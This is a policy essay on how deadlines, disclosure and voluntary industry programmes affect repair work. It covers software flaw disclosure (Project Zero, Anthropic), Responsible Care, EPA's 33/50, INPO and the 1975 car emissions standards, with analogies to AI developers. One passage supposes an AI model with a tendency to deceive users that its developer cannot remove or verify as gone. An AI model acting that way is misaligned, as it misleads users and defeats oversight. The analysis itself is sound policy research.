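AI developers may also not have the help that rescued late starters in 1999. Those firms could use tools and corrected software from others who had already worked on the same fault for the same deadline. The developer with the most capable AI system may be the first to face a new danger, and would then have no earlier work by others to use.

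## Software security flaws: measured repair times with and without deadlines

Nobody followed matched organisations through the Year 2000 repairs, so the effect of any single pressure is hard to measure. Software security offers better evidence because makers repair thousands of flaws every year, and the records often show when a maker learned of a flaw, when it released a repair and when the details became public.

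A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an attacker make a program do something its owner never intended. Typically, a researcher finds the flaw and tells the program's maker privately. The maker writes and tests a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and users then have to install it. An attacker may find the same flaw at any point. Much of the damage from an attack falls on users, so the maker may put off the patch. The researcher can press the maker to act by publishing the details, a step called disclosure, but attackers can then read them too.

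### How disclosure affects patching speed

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) measured how software makers respond to the disclosure of flaws. Its data came from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that receives reports of flaws and passes them to makers, and from SecurityFocus, a website that published flaws.

The study used a hazard model, which estimates how likely a maker is to release a patch on a given day if it hasn't already done so. Comparing average repair times would have been misleading, because a flaw that is still unpatched has no repair time to average. Disclosure raised the daily likelihood of a patch to nearly two and a half times its previous level. If a maker had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, users would wait 100 days on average. At 2.4% a day, they would wait about 42 days.

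An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at about the same level, 137%, and estimated that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Both versions found that makers patched severe flaws faster and that open-source makers, who publish their code, patched faster than closed-source ones. Makers were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better communication with makers and that its analysis was useful to them. If so, some of the delay came from makers not having a clear report, which a deadline by itself wouldn't fix.

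Disclosure was not random. The study understates the effect of disclosure if researchers tended to publish when a maker was ignoring them, and overstates it if they tended to publish flaws that were easy to patch. The data are also at least twenty years old. The study mainly measures what makers do after publication, whereas a deadline is supposed to get the patch out before publication.

### When a deadline is too short

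In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Arora, Telang and Xu modelled how long a body acting in the public interest should keep a flaw secret. To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose an unpatched flaw costs users an expected $10,000 a day while it is secret, because an attacker may find it anyway, and $100,000 a day once it is public. Suppose also that the software's maker could finish a patch in 60 days but would take 180 if left alone, and that everyone installs the patch immediately.

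Without a deadline, users lose $1.8 million. A 90-day deadline, which the maker just meets, reduces this to $900,000, and a 60-day deadline reduces it to $600,000. A 30-day deadline is worse than none because the maker can't meet it. Users lose $300,000 before publication and $3 million in the 30 days after it.

The model gives a similar result. Makers typically release patches later than would be best for society, so the public body should shorten the secret period, sometimes enough that the patch comes out on the day of disclosure. A longer secret period doesn't always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, the body can set an earlier disclosure date, but these users' ability to protect themselves may leave the others worse off.

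### Google Project Zero's 90 days

Google's researchers let software makers decide when to disclose flaws for more than a decade before adopting deadlines. Google Project Zero recalls that many fixes took over six months and that some flaws were never fixed. The team's 90-day limit was in line with some others at the time, such as the 90-day policy at Yahoo and the 120-day policy at ZDI, a programme that also reports flaws to makers (Google, 2015). Google (2015) argued that attackers invest considerably more in finding flaws than defenders do, so advanced attackers often already know about a flaw in a prominent product when Google finds it.

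According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), the team then enforced the limit even against Apple and Microsoft, publishing flaws in their products after both had missed the date. After the resulting controversy, it added a 14-day grace period in February 2015, which a maker could use only if it had already scheduled a patch within those 14 days.

By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had 1,927 reports from the period in which makers could ask for this extension. Makers had fixed 1,629 of the reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the extension, for a total of 96.9%. The remaining 60 became public without a patch.

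By the team's lifetime figures, 35 of 204 flaws became public without a patch before February 2015, so makers had fixed about 83% in time. After the change, they fixed about 85% within the original 90 days. Most of the improvement therefore came from fixes that arrived in the extra two weeks. Some makers may have slowed down because they could get an extension. The extra time may also have helped companies that release patches on a fixed monthly schedule, as many do. Project Zero mentions one whose release was due two days after the deadline.

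A high success rate doesn't show how many flaws makers would have fixed within 90 days without the deadline. Project Zero's account of its earlier experience suggests that the deadline made a difference. The team also reports that one maker's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But Project Zero designed the policy and chose these examples. It also acknowledges that some makers put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. To that extent, the deadline moved work from other flaws to the ones Project Zero reported.

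Google's Project Zero had extended a deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Google set these deadlines and could postpone them whenever it liked, but software makers had little reason to expect that it would.

In January 2020 the team also began waiting the full 90 days before publishing a flaw, even if the maker had patched it earlier. Security Magazine reported that the team hoped for faster and more thorough patches, since a maker that finished early would give its users more time to install the patch before publication. Willis (2021) reported no significant shift in how long makers took. One year without a comparison group is thin evidence, but it suggests that makers cared more about avoiding publication of an unpatched flaw than about giving users extra time. From 2021, under Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, the team published 30 days after any fix made within the 90 days.

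### Legal deadlines for installing and reporting

A patch doesn't protect anyone until they install it. To speed up patching at federal civilian agencies, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 22-01 in November 2021. The directive set up a public list of flaws that attackers had already used, each with a deadline for agencies to fix it. The default deadline was two weeks, or six months for flaws with an identification number from before 2021.

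Private firms could see the same list and dates, and CISA urged them to follow both, but the order didn't bind them. Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings based partly on scans of systems connected to the internet, reported in 2024 that federal agencies met the dates more often than other organisations. The legal duty may explain this, but agencies and firms also differ in budgets and equipment, and scans from outside miss much of what happens within a network. Bitsight ran the study itself and benefits if firms worry about slow patching. Because private firms could use the list too, the comparison can at best show how much the legal duty added to the effect of publishing the list and urging firms to follow it.

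The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets exact time limits for reporting flaws but not for repairing them. From 11 September 2026, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available. A maker that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. From December 2027, makers must also deal with flaws "without delay", which is the Act's only time requirement for repairs.

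The reporting duty is a mandate, but it applies at a later stage than Project Zero's deadline. Makers don't have to report a flaw to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, or inform affected users, until someone is exploiting it. Project Zero's 90 days are meant to get the flaw fixed before then.

### Shorter periods for an age of AI

In November 2026, Project Zero replaced its 90+30 rule. It now publishes a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the maker has fixed it, and the period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) gives the team's reasons, which all concern large language models. Attackers can use the models to find flaws faster, so someone else is more likely to discover a flaw while it is still secret. Attackers can also use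 them to work out more quickly from a patch how to attack computers that haven't installed it. The team now thinks it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that this takes no time, in which case waiting 30 days after a patch to publish hides very little from attackers.

The third reason is that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. It says that negotiating with makers over extensions, or over whether a flaw is fixed, is becoming unmanageable. It has therefore abolished the grace period, though hardware flaws may still get more time.

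In the invented example, if rediscovery by attackers raises the daily cost of a secret flaw from $10,000 to $50,000, a 90-day deadline costs users $4.5 million. A 30-day deadline costs them the same, with $1.5 million lost before publication and $3 million after. If secrecy is worth any less than this, the 30-day deadline is better, even though the maker misses it. Users would still do best if the maker could finish in 30 days, because they would then lose only $1.5 million. The case for the new policy therefore depends on how often attackers rediscover flaws and on whether AI helps makers write patches as much as it helps attackers.

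The AI developer Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to find flaws in other people's software, announced a similar change three days later. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it will cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic argues that models can now help develop fixes and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list of findings and noticed several patches that seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one case, another group had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and provided a fix well before Anthropic reported it. These cases show that different defenders find the same flaws, which makes it more plausible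 that attackers do too, but they don't show how often.

In June 2025, OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* left disclosure timelines open-ended by default because the company expected its models to find more, and more complex, flaws that might take longer to resolve. Anthropic also expected a large number of reports, but it later saw faster discovery as a reason to give software makers less time.

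People are already using AI to find software flaws in large numbers. Anthropic says partners in its Project Glasswing, which gives organisations access to its models to secure important software, found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026 (CNA, *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*). *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026) quotes Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, describing a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using AI.

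Repairs haven't kept up with reports. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Many of the reports were recent, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Project Zero's 96.9%. An earlier count allows a fairer estimate. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded a total of 1,596 reported flaws on 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those older flaws, about 61% of them would have remained unpatched more than five months later. Anthropic may not have heard about every patch, and VulnCheck complained that the company didn't update its list in the first three weeks, but missing records seem unlikely to explain most of such a large gap.

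Limited capacity is probably part of the explanation. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws, well above the 2,131 that Project Zero had counted in its whole history to July 2025. Suppose the volunteers behind an open-source project can fix four flaws a month. If they receive three reports a month, a deadline can make them start sooner. If they receive twenty, the backlog grows by sixteen a month whatever the deadline is, and the deadline only affects which flaws they fix first. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

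Makers raised similar concerns with Project Zero before it settled its schedule. They worried that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws and force them to repair Project Zero's findings ahead of more severe ones. Some might stop trying altogether, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change, giving makers almost 14 months to prepare for the 30-day limit. Anthropic says it will send a patch or another form of protection with its reports where possible. This may help more than the shorter deadline, because it lets small projects fix more flaws.

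Anthropic has also given maintainers 30 more days to fix serious flaws that had already passed its 90-day limit. The extension is understandable when so many flaws are waiting, but it makes the new limit less credible than Project Zero's, because maintainers have now seen Anthropic postpone a date.

The two organisations also disagree about whether serious flaws should have shorter deadlines. Project Zero gives every flaw the same period because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. The invented example supports this for a single flaw, because if both daily harms are ten times greater, every deadline harms users ten times as much and the best deadline stays the same. But a maker with more flaws than it can fix must choose which to fix, and Anthropic's shorter period for serious flaws gives it a useful reason to fix those first.

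### Repairs that are harder than a patch

Project Zero's results come from repairs made under unusually favourable conditions. The maker receives a detailed description of the flaw, can usually work out how to remove it, and can test the patch before release. The researchers who found the flaw can also check the patch. Since 2020, Project Zero has added the details of any incomplete fix to the original report without setting a new deadline, so a maker gains little by releasing a poor patch just to meet the date.

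The team also says it tried to choose a deadline that makers could realistically meet. The 97% success rate therefore partly reflects the choice of 90 days, and it would be a mistake to expect the same rate from a deadline set without knowing how long the repair takes.

Even within computer security, harder repairs have needed more time. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two sets of flaws in the design of processors. Anthropic's new policy lets it agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a shared technical standard. In these cases, one maker can't finish the repair alone, even under the threat of publication.

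An AI developer could patch a flaw in the ordinary code around its model much as any other software maker would. But if the model itself tended to deceive users, the developer might not know how to remove that tendency, and an outsider couldn't confirm with a few tests that it was gone. Publishing the problem after 90 days would still warn users and might push the developer to spend more on research, but Project Zero's record gives little reason to expect a repair by then.

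## Statistical studies of voluntary industry programmes

Project Zero pressed software makers from outside. In other industries, firms have promised as a group to manage a risk themselves, often after an accident damaged the whole industry's reputation. Researchers have tested whether firms that made such promises did better than firms that didn't. Many of these studies use pollution data, because American factories have had to report their toxic releases since 1987.

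### Who joins

A simple comparison of members and non-members can mislead because firms choose whether to join. Suppose a programme has no effect. The industry's old plants each release 100 tonnes of waste a year and can still make cheap cuts, so their releases fall by 10% a year. Its modern plants each release 20 tonnes and have already made the cheap cuts, so their releases fall by only 2%. If only the old plants join, members' releases will fall at five times the rate of non-members' but will still be much higher. An analyst could wrongly conclude from the trend that the programme had worked, or from the level that it had failed.

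Different programmes attract different types of firm. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Voluntary Certification* (Foster and Gutierrez, 2016) found that plants that could comply cheaply were more likely to seek certification under Mexico's Clean Industry Program. Dirtier firms were more likely to join the American chemical industry's programme. Comparing whole industries doesn't avoid this selection problem because, as Nash observes, trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public and government already thought an industry untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

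A programme can also change what non-members do. The Mexican authorities seem to have used certification to decide which plants to inspect, which led to more and better-targeted inspections. If uncertified plants cleaned up as a result, the gap between members and non-members would understate the programme's effect. The same is true when firms join to head off a law, since the threat of the law puts pressure on every firm in the industry.

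### Responsible Care and pollution

The main trade association for American chemical companies, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies.

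Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures and staff but let each firm choose its own targets. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that a firm could meet the requirement for ongoing reductions in waste by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress once a year. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

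King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted releases by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. Firms whose plants were dirtier than expected were more likely to belong to the programme in 1990. Large firms, well-known firms and firms in the dirtier parts of the industry were also more likely to belong.

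From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to other plants in the same line of business. The difference was 0.045 a year, which is small compared with the standard deviation of firms' yearly improvement, about 0.4. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time. That method removes lasting differences between firms, but it can detect an effect only through the few firms that joined or left during the study. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying the programme made its members worse, and more confident that it didn't make them better.

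The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half during the study. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction was about 11 percentage points higher than before among non-members, but only about two points higher among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn outside attention to the firms that had not joined, in which case the programme did reduce pollution, but at non-members' plants.

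Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms over a longer period, 1988 to 2001. Because firms chose whether to join, the researchers looked for factors that would lead a firm to join but wouldn't directly change a particular plant's pollution. Their earlier working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join, which would bring its Louisiana plant into the programme even though nothing in Louisiana had changed. Any change in the Louisiana plant's pollution should then be due to membership.

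By this method, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Releases across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline.

The exact figure is not very reliable. The working paper, which used a smaller sample, found no average reduction in pollution per employee. It found a 7% to 9% increase in air pollution per employee, but only in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that what happens in New Jersey affects Louisiana only through membership. If Dow responded to the pressure by moving dirty production to Louisiana, the method would wrongly attribute the added pollution there to the programme. Still, two teams using different methods found no sign that membership made firms cut pollution faster.

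### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants and 1,867 firms over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a 69.3% reduction.

This time they used firms' releases of certain hazardous air pollutants to separate the effect of membership from the choice to join. Federal law already required firms to reduce these pollutants, so a firm that released a lot of them could join Responsible Care at little extra cost. Those releases should have little direct connection with explosions or falls at work, although plants that handle such chemicals may be more dangerous in other ways.

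Details in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* give some reasons for caution. The study covered 304 accidents that had killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year, more than the 1.12 at other plants. The estimated benefit rests on the model's estimate that members' plants would have had 4.31 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. The result was statistically significant only at the 10% level, the loosest of the usual thresholds.

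When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants, a reduction of about 30% given members' actual accident rate. That would still be worth having, since they estimate the savings at $180 million a year.

If both findings are right, the same firms, under the same codes, had fewer accidents and released more pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to how much firms gained from each improvement. An explosion destroys the firm's own plant and brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs. Managers can make one less likely by giving safety more attention, and workers also want to avoid being hurt. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and the law didn't restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a firm could release them without paying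 for the harm. The programme seems to have helped where firms already had their own reasons to act.

The safety benefit may not have lasted. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

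### Adding outside inspectors

Critics had long complained that nobody outside the industry checked what members did. In 1992, the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 member plants and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other companies in 1996. When the group repeated its survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

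From 2005, the association required every member to obtain certification from an independent auditor. Researchers could then test the effect of certification by comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made this comparison for 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

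These results give little support to the view that independent audits would make voluntary programmes effective. One likely explanation is that the auditors certified a firm's management practices. They could confirm that a firm had a system for reducing waste, but the codes set no amount that it had to eliminate. Serious accidents are also rare, so a modest improvement in safety would be hard to detect.

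### The 33/50 programme and its target dates

Responsible Care called for continuous improvement but set no deadlines for specific results. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did set deadlines for its 33/50 programme, launched in 1991. According to Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the goals were to cut releases and transfers of certain toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, both from 1988 levels.

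Because the baseline was 1988, reductions made before the programme existed counted towards its goals. Suppose an industry's releases were already falling by 10% a year. They would be 27% below the 1988 level when the EPA launched the programme, 34% below it in 1992 and 52% below it in 1995. The industry would meet both goals on time without doing anything new.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied firms in the chemical industry and tried to correct for the fact that firms chose whether to join. They found that firms had strong incentives to take part, because joining brought public recognition and might help them avoid the costs of liability and mandatory rules. They also found that the programme significantly reduced releases. But Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, note a 2007 argument by Vidovic and Khanna that this effect vanishes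 once the analysis accounts for year-to-year changes that affect firms whether or not they join. On that view, releases were already falling for reasons other than the programme.

Later studies did not settle the argument. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program*, found that participants cut their releases significantly faster than others, but the difference was weaker when they used data on which firms had joined instead of more detailed data. Firm-level data may hide a real effect by counting plants that took no part. But a firm might enter the plants where it already expected to make cuts, and the detailed data would then exaggerate the effect. Li and colleagues also cite a 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran, which found that participants in several key industries did not reduce their releases, weighted by harm to health, more than non-participants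 did.

None of this shows whether the target dates made a difference, because every participant had the same two dates and no comparison group made the same promise without a deadline. Firms also faced no legal penalty under the programme for missing the dates.

### What regulators add to a promise

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel examined what makes firms keep a promise to police themselves. They studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had made that promise under an EPA policy that reduced penalties for firms that found and reported their own violations.

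Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance. They were less likely to if they had made the commitment under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law. Inspectors presumably spend more time on plants they distrust, which would tend to hide the benefit of surveillance, so the surveillance finding is probably not just a result of which plants they chose to inspect.

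The finding about threats complicates the bargaining models, in which a more likely law generally produces a stronger agreement. Firms that sign because of a threat may be the ones least interested in doing the work. The poor results for plants with bad records are also a problem for Responsible Care, because it attracted the industry's dirtier firms.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The usual example of successful self-regulation is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear utilities founded in 1979 after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other utilities, inspect each plant about every two years and grade it. Chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting, so an executive whose plant did badly has to face peers who know it. The grades also affect a utility's premiums at the industry's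 mutual insurer, so it has a financial reason to improve as well as a reputational one.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. The title refers to the utilities' dependence on one another, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Rees also stressed the role of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, which he called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice chosen to show the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. INPO therefore didn't need the power to punish its members as long as it could report them to a regulator that had that power.

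The statistical evidence for INPO's success is weaker than INPO's reputation suggests. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly all firms tend to adopt such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. Comparing the industry before and after 1979 doesn't isolate INPO's effect either, because the regulator also tightened its requirements after that year's accident at Three Mile Island. Rees explains convincingly how INPO could put pressure on a bad operator, but his account can't separate INPO's contribution from the regulator's.

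### Checks, sanctions and shared exposure

Andrew King later said in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programmes draw on the coercive power of campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and evaluate compliance clearly and impartially. Responsible Care's experience after 2005 suggests that impartial evaluation isn't enough by itself. An audit is more likely to change behaviour if it covers results as well as paperwork, and if a bad report has consequences, as at INPO, where it could mean higher insurance costs or a visit from the regulator.

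Shared exposure can bring firms together, but it doesn't ensure that they reduce the danger. Firms in both industries were exposed to one another's accidents, and Bhopal hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with the leak. King and Lenox argue that chemical firms shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by changing public perceptions instead of reducing pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that the harm one chemical company's accident did to others increased after the industry's crisis and decreased after the industry set up its new institution. Members may therefore have received much of the protection they wanted even if they didn't cut their releases. As this harm shrank, they also had less reason to press one another to improve.

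The nuclear utilities were also fewer in number, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to a cheaper rival. INPO had these advantages together with inspections, financial consequences and a regulator's backing, so we can't tell from its record which of them another industry could do without.

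## Legal and contractual deadlines: car emissions, train control and payment cards

The nuclear industry's own inspectors could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. That power is much harder to use against a whole industry. If a legislature sets every firm a deadline for some work and most miss it, closing them all may hurt the public more than the unfinished work does. Firms know this, so some may start late.

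### Why waiting can pay

Suppose a firm can start the work now or wait. Waiting saves it $20 million if the authority postpones the deadline, but costs it $60 million if the authority enforces the deadline, because the firm then has to rush the work or stop selling. Waiting saves money on average if the chance of postponement is above 75%, the point at which the expected saving and the expected cost are both $15 million.

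The chance of postponement depends on what other firms do. If only one firm in ten is late, the authority can penalise it and customers can buy from the other nine. A firm in that industry might put the chance of postponement at 20% and expect to lose $44 million by waiting. If every firm is late, the same firm might put the chance at 90% and expect to gain $12 million. It would therefore prepare if it expected the others to be ready, and wait if it expected them to be late. Each firm's delay makes delay safer for the rest, so they can all end up waiting without conspiring.

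*Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models a more deliberate version of this problem. A regulator wants technology that doesn't exist yet, so it sets a standard and reviews it after seeing the industry's progress. In the model, as summarised in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), firms that jointly decide how much to invest will invest too little if the regulator doesn't know what they can achieve. Poor progress may mean that the task is hard or that the firms didn't try, and a regulator who can't tell which may relax the standard.

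Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, instead assumes that the government knows the firm's costs but the firm doesn't know whether the government will give in. The firm can improve its product early, through long-term investment, or at the last minute, when the same improvement costs more. For instance, a car maker that has done nothing about fuel economy can still meet a standard by restricting which cars it sells.

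If relief is certain, the firm in Kleit's model does no early work. If last-minute work costs twice as much as the same amount of early work, the formulas imply that a firm that expects a 50% chance of relief does three-quarters of the ideal amount of early work, and one that expects a 90% chance does a quarter.

Kleit offers an explanation for why governments sometimes refuse relief. The agency in charge answers to the legislators who wanted the standard, so it prefers to enforce it. The head of government may want to overrule the agency, but firms can't be sure that he is able to. If he grants relief once, they learn that he can, and they will do no early work for the next deadline. He may therefore refuse relief now so that firms prepare for future deadlines, although he has less reason to do so shortly before an election, because the benefit of refusing comes later.

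Competition can also discourage delay. Yao treats the industry as a single decision-maker, but in Puller's model firms compete. A firm that can comply cheaply may then want a strict standard because it raises its rivals' costs. Puller's examples include Whirlpool, which invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher rules. Holding back should therefore be most attractive when firms are about equally unprepared or when they cooperate.

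### The 1975 car standards

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of pollution controls. On the last day of 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to force car makers to cut emissions. Cars of the 1975 model year had to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel (hydrocarbons) than the 1970 limits allowed. A similar cut in nitrogen oxides was due a year later.

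The EPA could suspend the 1975 standards for one year only. To do so, it had to find that the delay was essential to the public interest, that the company had made all good-faith efforts, that effective technology wasn't available, and that studies by the National Academy of Sciences didn't suggest otherwise. The good-faith condition was meant to stop a company from gaining time by holding back, a problem that Yao later modelled.

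Volvo asked for a suspension in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. The EPA had data on 500 test vehicles. Only one had met the limits in actual tests, and nobody had driven any of them the 50,000 miles over which the controls had to last. EPA head William Ruckelshaus adjusted the test results for differences in fuel, wear and equipment, concluded that the companies hadn't shown the technology to be unavailable, and refused all five applications. His evidence came largely from the companies, and he complained that they often sent in results without adequately describing the car or explaining why a test had gone badly.

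The four American applicants appealed, and in February 1973 a federal court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider (*International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, Leventhal 1973). If Ford, General Motors and Chrysler all missed the standards, the EPA could in theory shut down the car industry. But about one American job in seven depended on car production, so the court thought the agency would "undoubtedly never" do so.

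An EPA official, George Allen, had argued that wrongly refusing a suspension was safer than wrongly granting one. If the standards turned out to be impossible, the agency could relax them later, but it probably couldn't withdraw a suspension that companies had already relied on. Leventhal replied that relaxing the standards late would hurt whichever company had done the most work. If one of the big three failed, the EPA would probably lower the standard to the level that company could reach. Ford seemed to be ahead. Pollution controls at the time made cars less pleasant to drive, so Ford could end up paying for equipment that made its cars worse than its slower rivals' cars. A firm that expects the standards to be relaxed this way has a reason to wait, and also a reason to avoid being first.

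Ruckelshaus issued his new decision on 11 April 1973, and the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reproduces it. He estimated that 93% of General Motors' sales could be relied on to meet the 1975 standards, compared with 55% for Ford, 26% for American Motors and International Harvester, and zero for Chrysler. Leventhal had thought General Motors was behind Ford, but it now appeared to be well ahead, so even the order of the companies was difficult for outsiders to establish.

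The cars that passed mostly relied on a catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust that burns off pollutants. Ruckelshaus thought the converters worked and that the whole 1975 control system would make a car only about $160 more expensive than in 1973. He worried mainly that the industry would have to make more than ten million converters in the first year, with almost no experience of mass-producing them. A shortage of parts or a fault in the assembly process could stop production and put people out of work.

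Car makers had an obvious interest in exaggerating this danger, and Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted their warnings if nobody else had agreed. But one supplier of converter parts gave the same warning strongly, and another did so more mildly. Four other suppliers were more confident about their own production but didn't dispute that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Comparing the car makers' warnings with the suppliers' views was a sensible way to tell a real difficulty from an excuse, because the suppliers knew the technology and would have earned more if the date had held.

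Ruckelshaus postponed the full standards by a year but set interim limits. The national limits were about half what the 1974 rules allowed, and most models could meet them without a converter. California, with about a tenth of American sales, got stricter limits that he expected to require converters on every new passenger car. Each company would therefore have to learn to make converters on a smaller scale before using them everywhere. Ford and General Motors had proposed starting in California, but Time reported that General Motors' chairman was "dismayed" and that Henry Ford II promised to look for ways to soften both sets of limits.

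### Converters on time, standards late

Catalytic converters reached the market in the 1975 model year, the year of the original deadline. In 1973 General Motors had said that installing them on its 1975 cars was out of the question. By March 1975 it had them on 85% of its cars, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record's *Clean Air Act* (1975). Engineers no longer had to detune engines to reduce pollution, so fuel economy improved enough to more than cover the converters' added cost. According to the article, the reduction in emissions was 83% of the final goal.

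The companies kept asking for more time to do the rest. In December 1973 the Senate considered a bill to give them another year, and Senator William Scott proposed an amendment to make it two, which would have moved the standards to the 1978 model year (Congressional Record, 1973). The Senate rejected the amendment by 67 votes to 19, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *1973 Scorecard Vote* (1973). By early 1975 the companies had won two reprieves, were asking for a third, and wanted a five-year freeze after that. New York City's environmental chief complained of a double standard, since cities had to keep to their own clean-air timetables.

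The EPA granted the third delay. Time's *Environment* reported that the agency was mainly concerned about the converters themselves, not the $445 that the full standards would have added to the cost of a car. Researchers had found that converters turned sulphur in petrol into sulphuric acid, although an EPA researcher quoted in the *Science* article thought the risk was probably overstated. The delay gave the agency time to investigate a side effect that few people had expected when Congress chose the date.

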